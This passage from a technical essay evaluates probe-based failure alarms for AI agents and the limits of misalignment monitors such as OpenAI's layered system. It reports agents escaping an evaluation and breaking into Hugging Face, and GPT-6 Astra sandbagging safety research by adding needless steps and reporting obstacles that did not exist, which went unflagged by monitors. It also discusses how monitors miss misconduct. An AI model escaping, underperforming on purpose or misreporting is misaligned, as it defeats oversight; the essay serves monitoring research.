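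Stopping runs was much less useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tuned an alarm on 250 of Laguna's tasks and tested it on the other 250. The alarm used visible behaviour from the first five turns, not activations. A policy that relied on the alarm alone solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, than one that chose tasks by expected success and cost. It did no better than working through the tasks in turn without stopping any runs. Adding the alarm to the better policy changed the number of tasks solved by between −4.2 and −0.6, which is compatible with no effect.

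They then simulated alarms with different within-task AUROCs. Adding an alarm to the policy that already chose its tasks well began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and at about 0.93 with five million. If the alarm made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect alarm helped only with a budget of 25 million tokens, not with budgets from two to ten million. These requirements apply to any score, including a probe's, and the activation probes tested on the same coding runs averaged about 0.51. A system that can't choose its tasks might benefit from a weaker alarm.

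The requirement is so high partly because finishing a run in progress takes fewer tokens than starting a new one. Suppose an agent solves nine out of ten tasks of one kind and uses 100,000 tokens per attempt. After 20,000 tokens, finishing the current run takes 80,000 more, whereas a similar new task takes 100,000. Stopping is worthwhile only if the current run's chance of success has dropped below 0.9 × 80/100, or 72%. With a within-task AUROC of 0.53 and normally distributed scores, even the tenth of runs with the highest failure scores would succeed about 88% of the time. A good policy spends a small token budget mostly on such easy tasks. A larger budget also covers harder tasks, where more runs fail, which probably explains why a weaker alarm is enough at larger budgets.

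### Why one study favours stopping and the other does not

The two studies used different environments and models, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not replay an activation probe. But both results could hold even for the same data, because the studies use different measures. Ruan and colleagues measure the tokens saved while a fixed share of successful runs is allowed to finish, and they weight every successful run equally. In their replay, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count a solved task once, however many times the agent solves it.

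Take an invented example with 50 easy tasks, which the agent solves 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. It tries each task ten times, and all runs have ten rounds of equal cost. A probe recognises hard tasks perfectly but has no information about individual runs. The software stops every run on a hard task after round one:

| | No stopping | Stopping all runs on hard tasks |
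|---|---|---|
| Successful runs out of 1,000 | 500 | 450 |
| Success recall | 100% | 90% |
| Tokens used | 100% | 55% |
| Tasks solved at least once | about 83 | 50 |

The probe saves 45% of tokens while keeping 90% of successful runs, which is a good result by the first measure. But the agent no longer solves any hard task, and the probe's within-task AUROC is 0.50, which is chance level. If a probe's score mainly tracks task difficulty, we can infer that the successful runs it stops will mostly be the rare ones on hard tasks. A user with a hard task would then almost never get an answer, even though the system still keeps 90% of successful runs overall.

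We don't know whether this happened in TextCraft and WebShop, because Ruan and colleagues report only overall recall. They could calculate recall separately for tasks the agent usually solves and tasks it usually fails. They also suggest using the saved tokens for retries, which would bring their measure closer to the one in the replay, but they haven't tested this.

### Starting again or switching models

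Retries help only with some kinds of failure. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, match the remedy to the cause:

| Cause of the failure | Suitable action |
|---|---|
| The task is too hard for most models | Stop, or ask a person |
| The model is weak | Switch to a stronger model |
| This attempt went badly, though the model can solve the task | Try again |

In the invented example above, nine out of ten failures occur on hard tasks, where a new attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The other failures occur on easy tasks, where a new attempt succeeds 90% of the time. An alarm that tracks difficulty therefore flags the failures that a retry seldom fixes and misses the ones that a retry would usually fix.

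Shi and Assunção found signs of this problem in real coding runs. They trained predictors on the text of runs by seven models, each of which had tried the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. After they accounted for how hard a task was for other models and which model was running, adding the predictor's score barely changed the AUROC in any of the 18 versions they tried. None of the predictors used activations, so a probe might still do better.

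Their results also suggest that retrying a task can help more than switching between models of similar ability. In one collection, two Llama models tried each of 522 tasks at least four times. Differences between attempts by the same model at the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, while only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to a particular task. Choosing the model that had previously done better on each task raised the success rate on new runs by just 0.09 percentage points. Among the seven newer models, handing every failure to a second model raised the success rate by 6.91 points, but this assumes perfect detection of failures, and Shi and Assunção attribute the gain to the extra attempt.

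How the agent restarts also matters. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from the visible record of a coding run, again without activations. They set its threshold to flag about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting flagged runs from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because it repaired barely more failures than the successes it lost. Their own restart method raised the rate to 71.8%, solving about 26 more tasks out of 500 than with no restarts. They point out that an unsuccessful run may still contain useful code edits, which a restart from scratch discards.

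### Correcting a run in progress

An alarm can also prompt a correction while the run continues. Goel and colleagues tried this with their arithmetic problems, using the probe that recognises wrong values in the context almost perfectly. When the probe's score exceeded the threshold, the software did one of three things. These are the results for 65 corrupted problems and Qwen2.5-3B, where "rescued" means that a wrong final answer became right and "broken" means the reverse:

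| Response to the alarm | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check its work | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous calculation and replace the old result | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four versions of the next calculation and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several versions rescued four answers and broke none. Goel and colleagues emphasise how rarely this method breaks a correct answer, but it also uses the most computation, roughly ten times the usual amount. The counts are too small to show that any of the methods works. Even this result would occur by chance about one time in 16 if a changed answer were equally likely to be rescued or broken. It is also unclear whether the probe helped to choose the better version. Comparing its choices with random ones would help to test this.

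Redoing the previous calculation changed 37 answers, for a net gain of only five correct ones. It worked well for wrong units, fixing seven answers and breaking one, but not for the other error types combined, where it fixed 14 and broke 15. Across the models tested, it cut the share of problems that triggered the alarm from 96–100% to 32–39% without a matching gain in accuracy, so fewer alarms are poor evidence that a correction has worked. The models solved less than a third of these problems even without an inserted error, so their weak arithmetic probably contributed to the poor results.

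*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tests a system that intervenes when a model's longer reasoning goes in circles, drifts off topic or gets stuck. A probe reads the activations of Gemma 4 E4B after every second step, and when its score is high, the system adds guidance to the model's context. Khan and Khan tested it on six tasks, with three runs per condition. Compared with no intervention, quality rose by 2.04 standard deviations on the liar paradox and fell by 0.82 on the ship of Theseus, another philosophical puzzle. Of the other four tasks, two improved and two showed no change. The average gain was 0.47, but results varied so much across only six tasks that the true average could easily be zero.

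Khan and Khan present this as a feasibility study, and its data can't support more than that. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 comes from 35 examples that the model itself labelled, and the model also graded its own answers. In some runs the companion never intervened, yet quality was as good as or better than without it, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs could account for many of the differences. The study recommends companions for open-ended tasks but not for structured ones, such as designing an algorithm. The results for individual tasks don't support this, because the probe version improved algorithm design by 0.73 and left the other structured task unchanged.

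### Accurate alarms that lower success

The most extensive test of corrections used a critic that reads text, not an activation probe. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94. When it predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the context. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with adjusted and unadjusted probabilities, which makes four versions:

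| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several sources) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
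| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never raised the success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it lowered MiniMax's by at least 25 percentage points. It helped a little in ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail. The largest gain there, 2.8 percentage points for Qwen, was statistically significant.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple balance. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of these that the intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

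change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The intervention ruined successes far more readily than it rescued failures, but there were so few successes to ruin that the formula still gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. With the same r and d, an agent that fails less than 82% of the time would lose.

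Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the critic is secondary to how well the agent copes with being interrupted. They estimate that even perfect prediction would add only four to eight points. That limits what a better alarm could gain, but accuracy still matters for avoiding harm, because a perfect alarm would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Both r and d depend partly on the alarm:

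r = (share of failures flagged) × (chance that the intervention rescues a flagged failure)

d = (share of would-be successes flagged) × (chance that the intervention ruins a flagged success).

MiniMax's success on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38% in one version, so the critic must have interrupted at least 41% of the runs that would have succeeded (26 of every 64). This can happen even with a high AUROC, because the AUROC describes single steps and an agent can take up to 15. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks will interrupt about 40% of successful runs at least once. Ruan and colleagues designed their joint search to control this build-up of false alarms. The critic used the same threshold at every step. It could intervene at most three times per run, but one needless interruption may be enough to make an otherwise successful run fail.

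Since r and d are hard to know in advance, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deployment. If ten of the 50 tasks change their outcome, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so a pilot of this size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but is far too small to detect a gain of 2.8 points. A third set of runs, with the same number of interventions at random moments, would show whether a benefit depends on the alarm's predictions or simply on giving the agent another try.

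## Limiting what a probe-based monitor claims

Several AI companies use probes to choose which of their models' sessions need a closer look. A probe can score a great deal of traffic with little extra computation and pass a small part of it to slower checks that need more. Anthropic found that linear probes detected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, and that they worked well as the first of two stages. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both run cascades in production that start with a probe. The main purpose, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

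### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI monitors its own agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation. It expanded this system after July 2026, when its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers:

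| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1: a language model as reviewer | The recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| 2: an investigating agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code in isolation |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs and other records from outside the conversation |

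Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, states that OpenAI has tuned the first layer's probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. OpenAI also sends the layer 1 reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

Some of the most sensitive traffic bypasses the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier models' reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, go straight to the layer 1 reviewer. So does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

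The published successes are results for the whole system, which limits what we can learn from them about the probes. When OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident, the new system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. In September, the system detected a real escape from a training environment within 15 minutes, but the probes may not have been involved. OpenAI responded by pausing frontier reinforcement learning, which suggests that the run was of a kind that doesn't use them.

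OpenAI's description contains no detection rates. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI did not think it could yet confidently measure how much its earlier monitor for internal coding agents missed in real, open-ended traffic.

A detection rate would also have to be multiplied by coverage, the share of sessions the monitor reviews. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system for three weeks and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. If a monitor detects 94% of the bad sessions it reviews but reviews only 90% of all sessions, it detects about 85% of bad sessions overall. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems METR and Redwood found. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will also assess the monitoring of OpenAI's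 largest reinforcement learning run, so independent evidence on the current system may follow.

### How many flagged sessions are bad

Goodfire, an interpretability company and another of OpenAI's outside assessors, reported that its own monitor of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones. It later reported rates of 93% and 5.5%.

These rates alone don't tell a reviewer how likely a flagged session is to be bad. With π for the share of all sessions that are bad, r for the share of bad sessions flagged and f for the share of safe sessions flagged,

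share of flagged sessions that are bad = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f).

For 100,000 sessions and two assumed values of π, the earlier rates give:

| | 1% of sessions are bad | 0.1% of sessions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bad sessions flagged | 940 | 94 |
| Safe sessions flagged | 8,613 | 8,691 |
| Share of flagged sessions that are bad | 9.8% | 1.1% |

With the later rates, the last row would be 14.6% and 1.7%, so even the better version would be wrong about most of the sessions it flagged. Shutting down every flagged session or treating each one as misconduct would be hard to defend.

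The same monitor is very useful as a filter. If 1% of 100,000 sessions are bad, reviewers would read only the 9,553 sessions it flags and still see 940 of the 1,000 bad ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about 96 bad sessions. Among the sessions the monitor doesn't flag, about one in 1,500 is bad.

At a base rate of 1%, the later version misses ten more bad sessions than the earlier one but sends reviewers 3,168 fewer safe ones. That is a good trade if a missed session is a minor nuisance, but perhaps not if it could be a serious break-in.

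Later layers of review can make alarms more credible. Suppose a second reviewer catches 90% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would pass on about 85 bad sessions and 174 safe ones, so a third of its alarms would be correct. A third reviewer with the same rates would pass on about 76 bad sessions and three or four safe ones. Nearly all the remaining alarms would be correct, but the system would have missed almost a quarter of the bad sessions. The real result would probably be worse, because the reviewers may well make mistakes on the same sessions.

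The calculation also shows why the first layer should have high recall. A later layer can clear a safe session that the probe flagged, but it receives a bad session that the probe missed only if that session is in the random sample.

OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring, but false alarms still prevent it from alerting staff around the clock for all its traffic, according to Diario TI. It alerts staff at night only for frontier training, limits alerts for most other traffic to working hours, and has switched them off for internal Codex traffic.

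### Estimating what the filter misses

Reading every flagged session would reveal how many alarms are false, but not how many bad sessions the filter missed. The random 5% makes that measurable. If reviewers find b bad sessions in a random share q of the unflagged traffic, then

estimated number missed = b / q,

and with F for the number of bad sessions among those flagged,

estimated recall = F / (F + b / q).

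In the example with 1% bad sessions, the filter passes 90,447 sessions, of which 60 are bad. A 5% sample contains 4,522 sessions and, on average, three bad ones. If reviewers find three, they estimate 3 / 0.05 = 60 missed sessions and a recall of 94%. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on so few cases. A 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 12 to 175, or a recall between 84% and 99%.

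If 0.1% of sessions are bad, the filter misses only six, and there is a 74% chance that none of them is in the sample. Finding none would therefore be only weak evidence of high recall. Even if the filter missed 58, the sample would contain none about 5% of the time, and recall would be only 62%. Reviewers would need the results from about a million sessions to estimate recall as precisely as in the first example.

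The sample is useful for measurement, but it does little to catch bad sessions directly. It raises the share that reach a reviewer from 94% to 94.3%, and in the first example it increases the reviewer's workload by almost half. A company could get more information from the same amount of work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, say 20% there and 2% elsewhere, and counting each bad session found as five in the first group and fifty in the second. It should still sample the lowest scores, because an unfamiliar kind of misconduct could be there.

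The estimate can only be as accurate as the review of the sampled sessions. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of safe sessions, the sample will contain about 90 false alarms alongside the three real cases. Counting all 93 as bad would give an estimate of 1,860 missed sessions and a recall of 34%. Someone therefore has to investigate every positive result before using it in the calculation.

Misconduct that the reviewer can't recognise causes the opposite error, because it is never counted. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an example from OpenAI's report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra added unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag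 the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task appeared to be safety research and about 16% when it appeared to be capabilities work.

That difference appears only when many sessions are compared. A single session with a poor solution may look like an honest failure, so auditors who judge randomly chosen sessions one by one could wrongly conclude that the filter had missed nothing. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. These tests have known answers and can include many bad cases, but they measure recall only for the kinds of misconduct someone thought to include.

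### What a limited claim contains

A claim about a monitor should begin with what its label means and how the researchers assigned it. "Bad session" could mean a confirmed break-in, or only that a language model flagged the transcript as suspicious. Suppose a language model supplies the labels and flags 80% of the real cases, and a probe catches 94% of those. The probe's recall for all real cases could be from 75% to 95%, depending on how many of the cases the language model missed are caught by the probe.

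Labels for rare behaviour are scarce as well. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that, for spam and honesty detection with very few positive examples, training with many negative examples worked better on average than training with equal numbers of both. But extra negative examples can't make up for a lack of positive ones in the test set. A probe that catches 19 of 20 bad cases has a measured recall of 95%, though its true recall could plausibly be as low as 75%.

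The claim should then state when the probe reads the activations and whether the action has already happened. A probe that reads finished tool calls can still block them before they take effect, whereas OpenAI's internal monitoring runs alongside the agent's work. Its urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, so it can limit the damage from an action it didn't prevent. It is reasonable to say that such a system "detects" unauthorised actions, but saying that it "predicts" them requires separate evidence.

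It also matters whether an error rate applies to tokens, steps or sessions. *Rogue AI agents* describes OpenAI's classifiers as inspecting the model's activity at every token it generates. False alarms build up over tokens as they do over an agent's steps. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering a false alarm, 63% of safe 10,000-token sessions would have at least one. Real errors aren't independent, so the developer has to measure the rate on whole sessions.

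Anyone who claims that a probe detects failing runs should report the within-task AUROC alongside the pooled one, and the number of tasks that had both successful and failed runs. If each task was attempted only once, they should state that the within-task AUROC is unknown. The pooled AUROC is enough if they claim only that the probe identifies risky tasks.

*Rogue AI agents* also argues that an internal signal needs to offer a safety benefit over simpler behavioural methods. Testing this requires a run-blind baseline, a length baseline and one based on token probabilities. For a filter, the fairest comparison gives each method the same number of alarms. If reviewers can read 9,553 sessions out of 100,000, the comparison should count the bad sessions among each method's 9,553 highest scores. A probe might have a higher AUROC because it ranks moderately suspicious sessions better, yet find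 no more bad ones at the top. A large language model could do better than the probe on this measure and still be a poor replacement, because running it on all the traffic would take a lot of compute. Length and token probabilities take almost no compute, so a probe that can't beat them is of little use.

Developers should report separate results for tests on new tasks, new conditions and new model versions. One of Bhandari and Lingthep's probes averaged 0.64 over four conditions but scored only 0.431 under one of them, a conflicting system instruction. Developers should also repeat the test on each new model version, even if the probe is unchanged.

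The test material can also become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats the question of how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem, and warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A base rate measured in tests may therefore be wrong for real traffic, and the share of correct alarms calculated from it would then be wrong too.

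Researchers have to fix the threshold before the final test. Otherwise they can report 100% recall by setting it just below the lowest-scoring bad case. With 20 bad test cases, a threshold chosen this way would catch about 95% of new bad cases on average, and there is a 5% chance that its true recall would be below 86%. Researchers could also choose the threshold that makes the combination of recall and false-alarm rate look best, which would affect the reported false-alarm rate too.

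Finally, the claim should state which decision the score will be used for. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a post on activation classifiers that help "detect and interrupt" policy violations in real time. Good results as a filter don't justify using a probe to interrupt sessions, because interruption also requires evidence about the harm of false alarms, as the experiments on stopping and correcting runs showed.

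Using a probe in training is a bigger change still, because the training alters the model that the probe reads, so any detection rate measured beforehand has to be measured again. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a Goodfire technique that uses probes to reward a model for solving a task in the intended way. When a training sample triggers one of OpenAI's misalignment monitors, the company keeps the sample and leaves the reward unchanged, because a model penalised for revealing misconduct might learn to conceal it.

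### Two model statements

The following statements show how these requirements could fit into a short description. All the numbers are invented. The first is for a filter that selects coding episodes for review:

> The episode-risk filter uses a probe to score coding episodes by version 3.1 of the agent after the tenth turn. An episode counts as a failure if its final code does not pass the project's tests. Episodes above a threshold go to a reviewer, together with a random 5% of the rest. The developers fixed the threshold in March and tested it once, in April, on 400 new tasks with five attempts each. The agent failed in 40% of the 2,000 episodes. The filter flagged 80% of the failures and 30% of the successes, so 64% of flagged episodes were failures. Pooled AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for a predictor that used only the task description, 0.70 for length and 0.68 for token probabilities.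 Within-task AUROC was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.60. The developers do not claim that the filter can predict which of several attempts at a task will fail or find the action that caused a failure, or that stopping flagged episodes would help. They have not tested it on other versions of the agent or on projects in other programming languages.

The within-task score and the task-description baseline show that the filter in this example mostly identifies hard tasks. From the pooled score alone, a reader might have concluded that it detects failing runs. The filter still helps someone decide where a reviewer should look first.

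The second statement is for a check on individual payments:

> The action check is a probe that scores each finished payment call before the software executes it. Two people judged a call wrong if its recipient or amount differed from the user's request. A flagged call waits while a second model compares it with the request. The developers fixed the threshold beforehand and tested it on 5,000 calls from new tasks, of which 100 were wrong. The probe flagged 85 of these (95% interval 77% to 91%) and 245 of the 4,900 correct calls, so 26% of flagged calls were wrong. Pooled AUROC was 0.97, against 0.93 for token probabilities and 0.62 for the length of the call. Within tasks, the probe scored 0.92 and token probabilities 0.88. In a separate test with instructions hidden in web pages, the probe flagged 61 of 100 wrong calls. The developers do not claim that the probe can predict an error before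 the agent writes the call, notice a payment that the agent forgot to make, or judge whether the user should have requested the payment. They do not rely on it when the agent reads untrusted web pages, and they will repeat the test for every new model version.

The result with hidden instructions is important, even though it appears near the end. Combining it with the main test would give an overall recall of 73%, which isn't accurate for either condition.

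### Whether a filter needs an explanation

Some would object that a filter doesn't need much of this. Reviewers need a list of sessions that contains most of the bad ones, even if it also includes some harmless ones, and they don't care whether the probe detects deception, difficulty or the length of the prompt. Barez and colleagues accept probes for triage for similar reasons.

The objection is sound while conditions stay the same. But suppose Goodfire's earlier rates came from a probe that only detected whether an agent was handling passwords or access keys. In the original service, agents would handle them in 94% of bad sessions and 8.7% of safe ones. The company then uses the probe in a second service, where bad sessions mostly involve deleting data and only 30% involve passwords or access keys. The rate for safe sessions stays at 8.7%.

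If 1% of 100,000 sessions are bad, the filter now catches 300 of them instead of 940. But total alarms fall only from 9,553 to 8,913, which could easily look like ordinary variation. Because reviewers would be confirming fewer bad sessions, the company might even conclude that its agents were behaving better.

A random audit would reveal the problem even if nobody knew what the probe reads. The filter would miss 700 bad sessions, and a 5% sample would contain about 35 of them instead of three. This is the best argument for the objection, since regular measurement can serve many of the purposes of an explanation. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, the sample would contain only three or four bad sessions on average, and reviewers might need several months of traffic to be sure that something had changed. In both cases, reviewers would discover the failure only after the filter had let most of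 the bad sessions through.

The developers could have exposed the shortcut before the move by testing the probe on harmless sessions with passwords and harmful sessions without them, much as the banner study replaced a malicious banner with gibberish. Choosing such a test requires only a guess about what the probe might be detecting, not a full account of its mechanism. A company that hasn't attempted such a test has no good reason to expect the old detection rate in the new service.

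OpenAI's arrangements partly reflect this. Besides the random sample, it audits its current internal traffic and has people try to defeat its monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated training environments, so that OpenAI depends less on any single safeguard. If the password probe were the first layer of such a system, isolation might still prevent some of the harm from the 700 missed sessions, but reviewers in later layers would see only the 35 or so of them in the random sample.
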